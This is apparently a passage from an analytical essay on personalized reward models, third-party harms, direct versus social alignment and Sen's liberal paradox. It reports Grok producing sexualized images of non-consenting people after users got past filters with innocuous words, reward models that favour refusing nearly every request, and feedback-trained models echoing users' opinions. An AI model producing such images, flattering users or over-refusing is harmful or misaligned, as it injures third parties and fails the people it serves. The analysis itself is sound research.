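The abstract says that personalization "can introduce up to 20% safety misalignment", and the introduction describes a decline of up to 20% on safety and reasoning benchmarks. The scores for separate models don't support this. They fell by at most ten points on safety and seven on reasoning, and their only 20-point fall was in ordinary chat quality, from 96% to 76%. The conditional model lost 22 points on safety with P-SOUPS, but it predicted those users' choices no better than chance, so it had not learned to personalize.

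The pooled model also lost more than the separate models on every dataset, in both safety and reasoning. Further training on new preference data can erase some of what a reward model learned earlier, whether the data comes from one person or many. This explanation fits Dong and colleagues' figures better than their own, which is that optimizing for individual preferences causes the decline. Contradictory data probably makes the loss worse, since the pooled P-SOUPS model, trained on users who disagreed about everything, learned nothing about their preferences and lost the most.

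A lower average also doesn't show which way a model has drifted. *RewardBench* found that some reward models favour refusing almost every request and others favour complying with almost every one, and both types score poorly on safety. Some of the offensive text in the test would hurt third parties, but the score doesn't separate harm to them from harm to the user, and it wouldn't reflect a five-page memo at all.

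### Later results

Later results are mixed on whether information about the user makes assistants safer. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) reports that, in most categories, assistants with memories of their users, even harmless memories, gave in to harmful requests more often than assistants without memory. But in *CASTLE* (2026), a benchmark for AI in education, giving models a profile of the student raised average safety scores in all 15 areas of risk. *Personalized Safety in LLMs* tested six models on scenarios in seven sensitive domains and reports a 43.2% improvement in safety when they had information about the user.

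These studies gave a model information about the user instead of training a reward model, so none of them repeats Dong and colleagues' test. The two favourable studies also measured a different outcome, whether an answer is safe for the particular person who asked. A model told that a student is in distress can avoid a careless reply, which is valuable, but that doesn't show how its answers affect the classmate the student is angry with.

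Dong and colleagues' P-SOUPS users differ over expertise, detail and style, and PAL's simulated readers differ over length, so neither result shows whether a personal model adapts to a user who wants other people demeaned or harmed. *Beyond a Global Norm* (2026) comes closer by adjusting how much toxic language a model produces to suit each user's sensitivity, without retraining the model. The paper finds that this works, though sometimes with some loss of fluency or knowledge. It warns that overly permissive adaptation could amplify abuse or steer a model towards discriminatory speech. It also acknowledges that its user profiles may partly reflect how much toxic content people happened to encounter, so the system could mistake exposure to such content for approval of it.

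### The person an answer is about

A training record has four parts, and none of them records the preferences of anyone except the user. When an annotator chooses between two summaries of a Reddit post, the post's author has no say in which one is fair, and neither does the boss or former partner whom the post describes. A colleague who receives an email that an assistant drafted has no say in the choice between drafts either. Harm to these people lowers an answer's score only if the person choosing cares about them and chooses accordingly.

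This is also true of pooled data, but pooling can protect third parties by accident. Suppose 100 people ask for help with a complaint about a colleague, and 90 choose a civil draft while 10 choose a humiliating one. A pooled reward model scores the civil draft higher by $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$, and strongly optimizing for that score makes the humiliating draft extremely rare for everyone. With a separate model for each user, the 10 get the humiliating draft, and their colleagues lose the protection that the majority's choices had given them.

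Pooling helps only against tastes that most raters don't share. If all 100 raters are sellers who prefer a sales letter that leaves out the product's main fault, the pooled model will favour that letter too. Training a separate model for a minority also doesn't distinguish a neglected minority from a cruel one. Raising accuracy for the minority user from 35% to 71% counted as a success for personalization, and a similar gain for the ten would count as a success by the same measure.

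Instructions to annotators can protect third parties more deliberately. Long Ouyang and colleagues, whose 2022 paper set the pattern for training chatbots, asked raters to consider whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. If these goals conflicted, they told raters to put helpfulness to the user first when labeling training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. The instructions therefore covered harm to others but gave it less weight in the data that shaped the model.

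Someone choosing between two drafts at home has no such instructions. Personalization researchers have good reason to prefer this, since a common rubric hides the differences between people that they are trying to learn. Chen and colleagues include strict rubrics among the reasons existing datasets are poorly suited to studying diverse preferences, and they created partly artificial data to get around such limitations. One of those datasets is the source of the Reddit summaries, so the only real people in Dong and colleagues' comparison were following a rubric. Their data is also the only data on which separate models lost no safety. I wouldn't read much into that, because those annotators agreed on about half the pairs and summaries seldom raise safety questions. But because they followed a rubric, the comparison can't show how much protection is lost when real users choose without one.

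Studies of people using personalized assistants have the same gap. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 participants ask language models for advice daily for five days. Those with a personalized model changed how they sought advice and shared information. The Google DeepMind researchers note that effects outside the conversation, such as those on users' relationships, remain "largely unexamined".

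### Keeping a part that everyone shares

Several designs include a component shared by all users, which could in principle provide the protection that personal data lacks. Li and colleagues suggest that the shared part of their embedding, $e_0$, can represent what people agree on, such as factuality and safety, but their method doesn't ensure this. The shared part captures whatever the users' choices have in common, so if those choices are all about summaries, it will capture preferences about summaries. Li and colleagues measured how well the model predicted choices but not whether it stayed safe, and Dong and colleagues' published safety scores leave out the embedding model.

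PAL limits its users differently, because every ideal point is a mix of the prototypes and nobody can get a reward model more extreme than the prototypes allow. One person with a taste for cruelty would probably have little influence on the prototypes, but a large enough group could pull one towards its own taste. Every new user with similar choices could then reach that prototype after ten comparisons.

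The closest thing to a measurement comes from Dong and colleagues' experiment, in which every separate model started with the same safety training. Safety held up fully on the Reddit summaries but fell four points on Personal-LLM and ten on P-SOUPS. Shared safety training seems useful but not dependable, because later training can change any part of the model.

Preventing the user's data from changing the safety part would avoid this. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) suggests that future work could add common safety constraints while the system learns how to adapt to users, or pair each personal reward model with a shared safety model that filters unsafe answers. It gives no results for either approach. The shared part also wouldn't have to be learned from anybody's choices. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) scores answers against written rules based on a content policy, and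 its tests count needless refusals as well as unsafe answers. That method was designed for a single chatbot, so its results don't show how such rules would work alongside thousands of personal reward models that conflict with them.

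## How do conflicts between users come back as harm to third parties?

A personal reward model can't learn what its user's choices cost other people, because the training records leave those costs out. The proof that separate models remove the conflict depends on the costs being zero. To see what happens when they aren't, write user $i$'s welfare as

$$u_i = v_i(y_i) + \sum_{j \ne i} e_{ij}(y_j)$$

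where $v_i(y_i)$ is what user $i$ gets from their own assistant and $e_{ij}(y_j)$ is the effect on user $i$ of what user $j$'s assistant does. The effect is negative if it harms user $i$, positive if it helps, and zero if it leaves user $i$ exactly as before. It covers things like lost time, money or reputation. Whether it should also cover the annoyance of someone who merely disapproves of another user's assistant is a separate question.

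A personal reward model learns $v_i$, since user $i$'s choices are its only data. Let $y_i^*$ now stand for the output with the highest $v_i$. For any other list of outputs, user $i$'s gain from having everyone's favourites instead is

$$\underbrace{v_i(y_i^*) - v_i(y_i)}_{\text{never negative}} \;+\; \sum_{j \ne i} \underbrace{\left[e_{ij}(y_j^*) - e_{ij}(y_j)\right]}_{\text{either sign}}$$

The separability proof required this to be at least zero for every user. If even one effect varies with what another user's assistant does, the guarantee no longer holds. The favourites might still be best for everyone, for instance if what each user likes most also helps other people most, but nobody can know that without examining the effects.

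### Ann, Cora and the mocking image

Ann and Cora work together. Ann asks her assistant for something funny to post in the office chat, and the assistant can make either an image that mocks Cora or a harmless joke. The numbers are invented and are on a common scale.

| Ann's assistant makes | Ann | Cora | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| An image mocking Cora | 5 | −7 | −2 |
| A harmless joke | 3 | 0 | 3 |

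Ann's reward model has learned from her past choices that she enjoys mockery more, so her assistant makes the image, and the total is −2 instead of 3. Cora's assistant may suit her perfectly, but that doesn't help, because her loss depends only on what Ann's assistant does. Cora has also lost the small influence her choices would have had on a pooled model.

The Pareto principle can't settle which outcome is better, since Ann prefers one and Cora the other. The answer now depends on Wojtowicz and colleagues' weights, which made no difference while each model affected only its own user. If Ann's welfare has weight $w_A$ and Cora's has weight $w_C$, the image scores $5w_A - 7w_C$ and the joke scores $3w_A$. The joke scores higher unless Ann's weight is more than three and a half times Cora's. Hardly anyone would weight Ann that heavily, but the example is lopsided. If Cora lost 2 instead of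 7, the two outcomes would score the same under equal weights, and a slight extra weight for either woman would decide between them.

The developer again needs to know how strongly people feel, which comparisons barely record. If Ann preferred the image by 10 points instead of 2, the image would have the higher total.

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people in this position can sometimes solve the problem by bargaining. Ann gives up 2 by switching to the joke and Cora gains 7, so if Cora offered Ann something worth 4 to switch, both would be better off. But Cora would have to know about the image before Ann posted it and pay everyone who might want to mock her, which would also reward people for threatening to do so.

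Now suppose Cora can do the same to Ann, with the same numbers. Each cell gives Ann's welfare and then Cora's.

| | Cora's assistant mocks Ann | Cora's assistant makes a joke |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's assistant mocks Cora | −2, −2 | 5, −4 |
| Ann's assistant makes a joke | −4, 5 | 3, 3 |

Ann is 2 points better off with her mocking image whatever Cora's assistant does, and Cora is 2 points better off with hers whatever Ann's assistant does. So two personal models, each fitted without error, leave both women at −2 when both could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and here the Pareto principle does give an answer, because both women would prefer a rule that stopped both assistants. Gârbacea's proposal includes such a rule, which sets the same limits for everyone on content that harms third parties. Her "genuine Pareto improvement" depends on that rule working.

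### Alignment with the user or with everyone affected

Adding up everyone's welfare and grouping the terms by assistant gives

$$\sum_i u_i = \sum_j \Big[\, v_j(y_j) + \sum_{i \ne j} e_{ij}(y_j) \Big]$$

Each bracket depends on only one assistant, so a developer who wants the highest total can still give every user a separate model, but has to train it on the whole bracket instead of on $v_j$. For Ann's assistant, the bracket is −2 for the image and 3 for the joke. The hard part is finding the −7, because the record of Ann's choices doesn't include it.

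The two training targets correspond to direct and social alignment, a distinction Korinek and Balwit (2022) draw in *Aligned with Whom?*. An AI system is directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, whatever it does to other people. It is socially aligned if its goals are consistent with society's broader goals, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. An assistant that makes the mocking image is directly aligned with Ann but socially misaligned. Korinek and Balwit point out that many definitions of alignment leave unclear which kind is meant. Paul Christiano's definition, an AI that tries to do what its operator wants, is about direct alignment, while definitions that refer to "our" objectives or values leave open who "we" are.

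Personalized alignment is direct alignment one user at a time, and researchers mostly measure it that way. Dong and colleagues scored reward models on how well they predicted each user's choices, so a model that learned Ann's taste for mockery would score well. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) describe a more general "evaluation gap", in which AI researchers tend to test a model by itself and can miss problems that arise once it operates among people, institutions and other assistants. They argue that an assistant should respond to the competing claims of users, developers and society.

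Direct and social alignment can coincide if the user cares enough about other people. Suppose Ann gives Cora's welfare a weight of $a$ relative to her own. The image is then worth $5 - 7a$ to her and the joke is still worth 3, so she chooses the joke once $a$ exceeds 2/7, or about 0.29. She can care much less about Cora than about herself and still choose the joke, but she has to know what the image would do to Cora. Korinek and Balwit warn about relying on altruists to run AI systems, because an altruist who is wrong about what society wants, and whom no democratic process can correct, is in effect a dictator.

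Social alignment can allow some harm to third parties. If the harm to Cora from the image were only 1, the total would be 4 with the image and 3 with the joke, so a developer who maximizes the total would allow the image. Some effects on third parties are beneficial. Korinek and Balwit mention research tools whose benefits to society far exceed what their developers earn. Similarly, suppose Ann's assistant fixes a software fault and could also post the fix publicly, which would leave Ann worse off by 0.1 and other people better off by 10 in total. A model trained only on Ann's choices would not post it.

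A sum with equal weights is one possible standard, and Korinek and Balwit also describe one that considers only the worst-off person. Both standards favour the joke, but they differ in other cases, and the developer again has to combine conflicting preferences into one ranking. Korinek and Balwit cite Arrow's result and conclude that society can't produce a complete ranking, and their more modest test uses a partial one. If people broadly agree that A is better than B and C but not on how B compares with C, a system that picks B or C over A is socially misaligned, while a choice between B and C breaks no agreed norm. Most people would probably agree that making a sexual image of a colleague without her consent is wrong, but they would disagree about a caricature. The partial ranking therefore clearly covers the worst outputs but leaves much everyday unkindness undecided. Agreement also shrinks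 as the group grows, so an office might settle the caricature question when a whole country couldn't.

Korinek and Balwit call whoever creates, runs and controls an AI system its "operator", and they note that different parties could fill these roles. With a chatbot they usually do, since a company builds and runs it and a user tells it what to make. When the output harms a third party, the company and the user can each blame the other.

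### Harm the user wants

That dispute arose over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, available through the social network X or a separate app. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) describes what happened. In spring 2025, xAI let people on X tell the Grok account to generate images and then to edit them. On 23 and 24 December 2025, the company added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those posted by other people. Within days, users were turning photos of identifiable women and children into sexualized images. The companies told the Commissioner that "adversarial users" had got around the safeguards with harmless-looking words such as "paint" and "floss".

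There is no exact count, but the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children. The Commissioner took no position on the volume but concluded that such images were present, which the companies didn't deny. X reported removing 126 posts after complaints from users in Canada, a figure that excludes other countries and unreported posts. xAI said it had no reliable way to produce a breakdown for its separate app.

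The Commissioner found that the companies had no valid consent from the people in the pictures. The law required express consent because the images were sensitive, created a real risk of psychological, reputational and financial harm, and weren't something their subjects could reasonably have expected anyone to make. People had posted the original photos for unrelated purposes, such as sharing a holiday with friends, and some subjects hadn't posted the photos themselves. The case closely fits the definition of a spillover, since the harm fell on people who hadn't agreed to any of this.

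The companies replied that users bear primary responsibility for what they generate, and X described the use of personal information as "initiated and determined by the user". The Commissioner rejected this argument because the companies had developed the tool, hosted it and offered it to the public as a business. Users requested the particular images, but the companies decided how the tool would respond to such requests.

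The Commissioner judged the complaint well-founded under Canadian privacy law but, as of 11 June 2026, unresolved, because the companies hadn't shown that their new safeguards worked. BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* reports that the companies refused to suspend the image tool but promised quarterly reports and outside audits. *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026) describes a separate Reuters finding that Grok kept making sexualized images of people even when users told it the subjects hadn't consented.

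Several other authorities have acted but haven't reached a conclusion, so their claims carry less weight than the Canadian findings. The European Commission opened formal proceedings in January 2026 (Jahangir, 2026, *Regulators Are Going After Grok and X*). In October, Ofcom, the British communications regulator, had gathered its evidence but hadn't decided whether X had complied with the law. Virginia and Oregon have since sued (Barmann, 2026, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*).

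Companies can also overlook third parties when they assess their own risks. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) examines the three annual risk reports that X has published under European law. None of them assessed Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on X a "low risk item". Their discussion of protecting minors mostly concerns children as users, covering age checks and access to the platform, but the children in the Grok images didn't need an account to be harmed.

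None of this involved personal reward models. Grok was one shared system that followed instructions, so the case shows that a shared model doesn't protect third parties if its developer lets it carry out harmful requests. Users had to find words that got past the filters, and personalization could reduce that effort. Each image they kept or asked for again would be a record of what they wanted, and a reward model trained on those records could learn to score such images highly for those users.

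*Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) raises the same worry about text. It describes a user who adapts a model to write misogynistic comments in bulk, or to argue against women's rights online on the user's behalf. The comments would harm the women who read them, while the assistant would be working as the user intended.

### Harm as a by-product

Someone who writes a five-page memo doesn't want to waste a colleague's half hour. The wasted time is a side effect of something else the writer wants, so the assistant can often prevent it with little loss to the writer. Suppose the writer values the memo at 5 as it stands and at 4.9 with a half-page summary on top, because the summary looks fussy. The colleague loses 3 with the plain version and 0.5 with the summary. The combined value is 2 without the summary and 4.4 with it, but an assistant that follows the writer's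 scores will leave the summary out to gain the writer 0.1. Ann's case is harder because she enjoys the mockery itself, so removing the harm removes the benefit.

Korinek and Balwit's examples suggest that some by-products are failures of direct alignment too. In one, Ted develops software to screen job applicants and leaves out race to avoid racial bias. The system infers race from names, addresses and schools anyway, and its decisions are biased, which harms applicants and isn't what Ted wanted. In another pair of examples, Mark builds a system that recommends posts on a social network and discovers that it increases political polarization. If this dismays him, he gave the system too narrow a goal, and direct alignment has failed. If he doesn't mind and keeps the system running, it is doing what he wants, and only social alignment has failed.

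Personalization could therefore reduce by-product harm when the user is considerate. An assistant might learn that its user hates wasting other people's time, and add the summary. But it would have to learn this from choices that reveal her concern for readers, and a user who picks between two drafts is mostly judging which one reads better to her. She may never find out that her colleague stopped reading on page three.

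Personal assistants also collect information about people who don't use them. The privacy policy that xAI presented in the Canadian case lets the company collect personal information that users supply about themselves or others, including in files, images and voice recordings. Someone who describes a friend's illness to get advice hands over the friend's medical details. An assistant that needs to know more about its user's life to be useful will also store more about the people in that life. The policy is evidence that this kind of collection happens, but it doesn't show that anyone has been harmed by it, and the Commissioner's findings concerned sexualized images.

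### When two assistants want the same thing

People often lose things to one another without being wronged. Suppose Ann and Dev each have an assistant bid for the same flat. The owner will accept any rent from 1,000 a month, Dev would pay up to 1,200, and Ann would pay up to 1,500. If Ann weren't looking, Dev would get the flat for 1,000. With both assistants bidding, the rent rises until Dev's assistant drops out at 1,200 and Ann gets the flat.

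| | Dev's gain | Ann's gain | Owner's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only Dev bids | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Ann and Dev both bid | 0 | 300 | 200 | 500 |

Ann's arrival costs Dev 200, but economists usually don't count this as a spillover. The owner gains exactly what Dev loses, so the higher rent transfers money without destroying value. A spillover is also an effect that the user doesn't bear. Ann's rent equals what the flat was worth to Dev, so she bears the cost of keeping him out, even though the money goes to the owner. This reasoning treats willingness to pay as a measure of value, so if Dev needs the flat more but earns less, the table doesn't show it.

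Korinek and Balwit use a wider definition, under which an externality exists whenever an AI system affects others without their agreement and without compensation. This includes what economists call pecuniary externalities, which work through prices. Their example is AI that replaces workers and pushes down wages. They also say that a company that improves its AI and takes customers from a rival imposes an externality on the rival, though one that social norms permit as long as the competition is lawful and benefits consumers. The narrower convention, which excludes such losses, suits personal assistants better, since otherwise nearly every successful purchase of something scarce would count as harm to a third party. But it works poorly for wages, because a developer can't assume that the people who gain will compensate the workers who lose.

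The defence of Ann depends on her paying a price. Suppose a clinic releases ten free appointments at eight each morning, and Ann's assistant books one the instant it appears. The appointment is worth 2 to Ann, who wants a routine check, and 9 to Dev, who is in pain and was a second too late. Ann pays nothing for displacing him, and the total benefit is 7 lower than if he had got the appointment. If everyone then gets a fast assistant, the clinic still has ten appointments, but all the patients are paying for speed. Gabriel and colleagues warn that assistants could create collective action problems like this, and that people with an assistant could have an advantage over people without one. They also expect that cooperative assistants could find agreements that people would have missed. Ann's assistant could offer Dev the slot in exchange for one next week, if its developer had trained it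 to do more than compete for her.

A private deal also creates a spillover when one side deceives the other. Suppose a seller's car is worth 2,000 to him and 1,500 to a buyer who knows about its faulty gearbox. The seller's assistant writes an advert that hides the fault, and the buyer pays 2,500. The seller gains 500 and the buyer loses 1,000, so the deal destroys 500 of value. The buyer didn't agree to this deal, because the buyer thought the car was sound. Korinek and Balwit list systems that trick consumers into purchases among their clearest examples of externalities.

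Rivalry also complicates the formula, because the effect of Ann's bid on Dev depends on whether Dev's assistant is bidding for the same flat. The effect therefore has the form $e_{ij}(y_i, y_j)$. The total no longer splits into one bracket for each assistant, so a developer can't work out how Ann's assistant should behave without knowing what the other assistants will do.

### Effects spread across everyone

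Some effects are too small for any one person to notice, like those of the news filters Gârbacea worries about. Suppose a million people each have a filter that matches the news to their opinions. Each filter benefits its user by 2 and harms every other person by 0.000003, because it makes public debate slightly worse. Each user then loses about 3 to everyone else's filters and ends up at −1. If nobody used a filter, everyone would be at 0, but a user who switched theirs off alone would lose 2 and spare each other person only 0.000003. Ann and Cora were in the same position, except that Cora knew whom to complain to, while here no single user causes much of the harm.

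Kirk and colleagues argue that personalized language models could harm society by reinforcing individual biases, which they call a negative externality. A model that adapts to its user's views confirms them, so the user meets fewer opposing arguments, and society becomes more polarized and less cohesive. Their evidence comes mostly from social media and recommender systems, since no company had offered a personalized language model at scale when they wrote. They cite work from 2017 that found ideologically segregated social networks to be an important driver of political preferences in the 2016 American election. They also cite research in which larger language models trained with human feedback became more likely to repeat a user's opinions back to them. That research concerns ordinary chatbots, so pooled training doesn't prevent flattery either. Their argument that personalized models could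 increase polarization is plausible, but it relies on analogy.

A shared model, by contrast, could make everyone more alike. Gârbacea cites a study in which people's essays became more neutral after prolonged use of AI models. This is direct evidence of convergence, but the study measured what people wrote, which may not match what they believe, and a neutral essay can be a fair one. Kirk and colleagues suggest that if millions of people use the same chatbot for information and writing, they can adopt its habits of language. Those habits may come from very few people, since in one training dataset they examined, five contractors supplied half the data, and in another about 20 workers supplied 80%. They also report a finding that more training on human feedback gave a model stronger views on issues such as gun rights and immigration, and a slant like that in a shared model would reach every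 user.

Uniformity can be a spillover for the same reason polarization can. Each person gets a decent answer, but everyone loses some of the variety of ideas they would have found in one another's work.

Personal models could make people within a group more alike and also widen the gap between groups. Kirk and colleagues note that a system which learns about one user from similar users tends to make those users more alike. Suppose four people hold opinions at 2, 4, 6 and 8 on a ten-point scale. A shared model that moves everyone halfway towards the average of 5 leaves them at 3.5, 4.5, 5.5 and 6.5. A system that sorts them into two groups and moves each person halfway towards their group's average leaves them at 2.5, 3.5, 6.5 and 7.5. The members of each group are then 1 point apart instead of 2, while the two people nearest the middle are 3 points apart instead of 2.

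## Does it count if people object to what other users' assistants do?

Cora suffered when Ann's assistant mocked her, and the colleague with the five-page memo lost half an hour. People can also object to another user's assistant when it does them no such harm. Suppose Petra thinks that no chatbot should write explicit stories for anyone. Luke asks his assistant for one and reads it alone at home. Petra never sees it, and Luke treats her no differently afterward, but she hates the idea.

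Petra's preference is nosy, meaning it concerns what other people receive or do, even when this doesn't affect her. Luke's wish for the story is self-regarding, since it concerns only what his own assistant does for him. If a developer counts nosy preferences in the welfare formula, Petra's distaste becomes a negative effect of Luke's assistant on her, like Cora's −7, and separability fails. In a large population, somebody will nearly always have a preference like Petra's.

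### Sen's two readers

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, showed that nosy preferences can set two modest principles against each other. His example had a prude, a lewd reader and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. In a version for assistants, an explicit story could go to Petra, to Luke or to nobody, and the two of them rank the outcomes like this:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
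|---|---|---|---|
| Petra | Nobody gets it | Petra gets it | Luke gets it |
| Luke | Petra gets it | Luke gets it | Nobody gets it |

Petra would rather read the story herself than have Luke enjoy it. Luke would like to read it, but he would enjoy Petra's discomfort even more.

Under Sen's weak Pareto principle, society ranks one outcome above another if everybody prefers it. His other principle, minimal liberalism, requires that at least two people each have sole say over how society ranks at least one pair of outcomes. Letting each user control their own assistant satisfies minimal liberalism. Petra decides between "Petra gets it" and "nobody gets it" because they differ only in what her assistant does. Luke likewise decides between "Luke gets it" and "nobody gets it".

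The circle takes three steps:

1. Petra would rather nobody got the story than get it herself, so society ranks "nobody" above "Petra".
2. Luke would rather get the story than have nobody get it, so society ranks "Luke" above "nobody".
3. Both would rather Petra got it than Luke, so by the Pareto principle society ranks "Petra" above "Luke".

Together, the two principles rank "Luke" above "nobody", "nobody" above "Petra", and "Petra" above "Luke". So whichever outcome a developer picks, one of the principles ranks another outcome higher.

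Sen proved that no rule can satisfy both principles for every set of preferences people might have, though many sets create no conflict between them. If Petra and Luke cared only about their own reading, Petra wouldn't mind whether Luke got the story, and giving it to him would satisfy both principles.

An assistant can also write the story for both of them, which a single copy of a book doesn't allow. Suppose Petra loses 1 if she reads the story and 2 if Luke does, while Luke gains 1 if he reads it and 2 if Petra does. Each cell gives Petra's welfare, then Luke's.

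| | Luke's assistant writes it | Luke's assistant doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Petra's assistant writes it | −3, 3 | −1, 2 |
| Petra's assistant doesn't | −2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Petra does better without her own copy of the story whatever Luke does, and Luke does better with his whatever Petra does. So Luke gets the story and Petra doesn't, which gives Petra −2 and Luke 1. Both would prefer the reverse, which gives Petra −1 and Luke 2. This is another prisoner's dilemma, and *Negative Externalities and Sen's Liberalism Theorem* (Saari and Petron, 2006) credits the connection to a 1975 article by Ben Fine.

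### Mishra's argument for narrow models

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies Sen's theorem to RLHF. He gives each annotator a protected domain, a set of choices in which only that person's preference should count, such as whether an assistant avoids certain stereotypes about race or gender. He concludes that a democratic method can let at most one annotator build in private ethical preferences regardless of what the others want. He infers that any model trained this way will be misaligned with every user in some respect, and recommends that developers instead build a family of models, each aligned narrowly with a particular group or task.

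Mishra's example produces a consistent ranking, not a circular one. Two annotators rank three statements about a political party: that it is fascist (1), that it is not fascist (2), and that its agenda is too complicated for either label (3). Annotator A dislikes the party but would rather stay neutral than reveal it, and ranks the statements 3, 1, 2. Annotator B ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra argues that respecting individual preferences puts 3 above 1 and 2 above 3, and that this is inconsistent. But together those two requirements give the ranking 2, 3, 1, which also matches the only preference A and B share, 3 over 1.

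A circle would require both annotators to prefer 1 to 2. If A's ranking stays the same and B still prefers 2 to 3, B must rank them 1, 2, 3. B would then most want the model to call the party fascist, but the annotator Mishra describes feels strongly that the party isn't fascist.

A better example could fix this, but the conclusion would still be too strong. Sen's theorem shows only that some sets of preferences cause a conflict, not that every model will fail every user. Minimal liberalism also concerns outcomes that differ only in one person's private affairs, and what a shared chatbot tells everyone about a political party isn't private to either annotator. A single model that gives everyone the same answer will disappoint one of the annotators simply because they want different answers. The theorem fits personal assistants better than it fits the pooled models Mishra criticizes, because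 each user of a personal assistant has a private part of the outcome.

That weakens his case for narrow models. One of his examples is a student who prefers not to encounter racist language from a classroom chatbot. Her preference is self-regarding, and a model of her own could satisfy it completely. But if she also wants the chatbot to keep such language from every other student, her own model can't help, because the language she objects to comes from the other students' models. Splitting one model into many removes disagreements about what each person's own assistant should do, but not disagreements about other people's assistants.

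### Petra and Luke with personal models

If a developer gives Petra and Luke each an accurate personal reward model, Luke gets his story and Petra gets none. No contradiction arises, because nobody has to rank the outcomes for society. But the result violates the Pareto principle, since both would prefer Petra to have the story and Luke to go without.

The developer would not learn this from the training data. Petra's choices show that she doesn't want the story, and Luke's show that he does, but neither of them compares an outcome in which Petra reads it with one in which Luke does. Saari and Petron trace Sen's circle to a similar gap. When Petra and Luke each decide alone whether they get the story, the rule ignores their preferences about what the other gets. The information that remains is exactly what two people with circular preferences would have supplied.

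Gârbacea's "genuine Pareto improvement" also fails here if nosy preferences count. Under a shared model that refuses to write explicit stories for anyone, Petra and Luke are both at 0. With personal models, Luke rises to 1 and Petra falls to −2. If a developer instead trained each assistant on its total effect on everyone, including disapproval, Luke's assistant would refuse to write his story, because it is worth 1 to him and −2 to Petra. Petra's assistant would write hers against her wishes, because it is worth −1 to her and 2 to Luke. That pair of outputs has the highest total of the four possible pairs, at 1. Hardly anyone would want such an assistant, which is a good reason to doubt that Luke's amusement at Petra's story belongs in the sum.

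Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992) argue that Sen's definition of rights often clashes with what people ordinarily mean by a right, and propose describing rights with a game form. A game form lists what each person may do and what happens for each combination of choices, so a right is a permission to act instead of a power to fix part of society's ranking. This describes personal assistants well, because the developer gives each user a set of controls and the outcome depends on how they all use them. Defining rights this way removes the circle but not the bad outcome, since the table of four outcomes above is itself a game of this kind and still ends at −2 and 1. Saari and Petron quote an earlier remark by the same three economists that the problem persists under virtually every plausible idea of rights they could think of. Zamora Bonilla describes a 2019 proof by Chung that individual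 rights can still conflict with the Pareto principle under more sophisticated assumptions about how differently people see the world.

Two users are in this position only if both care more about what the other reads than about what they read themselves. If Petra objected to Luke's story but wouldn't read it to stop him, she would most prefer that nobody read it, then that Luke did, and last that she did. She and Luke would no longer both prefer her reading it to him reading it, so there would be no circle. *Constitutional and Liberal Rights* (1996) argues that such paradoxes are unlikely, and do little harm when they occur, if the people who wrote the constitution chose the right actions to protect. By analogy, a developer who lets users control only what is mostly their own business should rarely run into Sen's circle.

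Ordinary disapproval is much more common, and it can cause trouble without a paradox. Suppose a million people each dislike the thought of Luke's story by 0.000002. Together they lose 2, Luke gains 1, and a developer who counts every preference equally will train his assistant to refuse. The figures resemble those for the news filters, but the filters did a little damage to everyone by changing the public debate they took part in, whereas Luke's story reaches nobody except Luke. Petra can't see what his assistant writes, so her distress depends on what she believes about it. If he gave up the stories and she didn't hear of it, she would feel no better. If she objects instead to the fact that he reads them, whether or not she ever knows, it is hard to say what she has lost.

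### Letting the two users trade

Petra and Luke would both gain if she agreed to read the story and he agreed not to. Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 that rights should be alienable, meaning that their holders can waive or trade them. Each person would still have the final say by default, and the Pareto principle would override that only when everyone would be better off. Chang (2000) defends this solution in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, arguing that a liberal who stopped the trade would be protecting two adults from their own preferences without making anyone better off.

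Sen doubted that such trades settle the matter, partly because Luke may not be able to make sure that Petra reads the book once she has it. Chang replies that this shows only that the trade is hard to arrange, not that it would be bad if it happened. That is a fair answer about ethics, but a developer would still need a way to enforce the trade. A developer could let Luke lock a setting that only Petra can unlock, but he could easily get the story from another chatbot. Petra's assistant can show her the story, but it can't make her read it.

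Repeated dealings could partly replace a contract. Saari and Petron point to tit-for-tat, a strategy in which each person starts by cooperating and then copies whatever the other did last time. Suppose the two assistants face the same choice every week. If Petra backs out once, she gains 1 that week, because she skips the story while Luke still abstains. She loses 2 the week after, when she reads a story again to restore the deal and Luke copies her by backing out. So the deal holds if both care about next week at least half as much as about this week. But tit-for-tat works only if each can see what the other's assistant did, so both would have to give up the privacy of their conversations.

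Sen also complained that Gibbard's rule always sacrifices personal rights and never the Pareto principle, so preferences about one's own life give way to preferences about other people's. Chang answers that this happens only when the same person ranks them that way. Petra herself would put up with the story to keep it from Luke, and overruling her would disrespect her own priorities. This answer is convincing when the two people are on equal terms, but less so when one has power over the other. If users can sign away control of their assistants, a landlord or an employer can make signing a condition of a lease or a job, and the person who signs will really prefer that to losing the flat or the job. A developer who makes these controls tradable therefore needs rules about who may ask for them.

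Sen's deepest doubt is whether Petra and Luke would want to trade. They may believe that everyone should be free to read what they like, and see nothing good in trading that freedom. Chang accepts this but denies that it leaves a conflict. If Luke refuses the trade on principle, he doesn't prefer its outcome, all things considered, so the two aren't unanimous and the Pareto principle doesn't apply. Sen replies that the trade could still make Luke happier, and that if the Pareto principle is about happiness, letting him refuse violates it. Chang responds that a Pareto improvement loses its moral force when one of the people it benefits would rather not have it.

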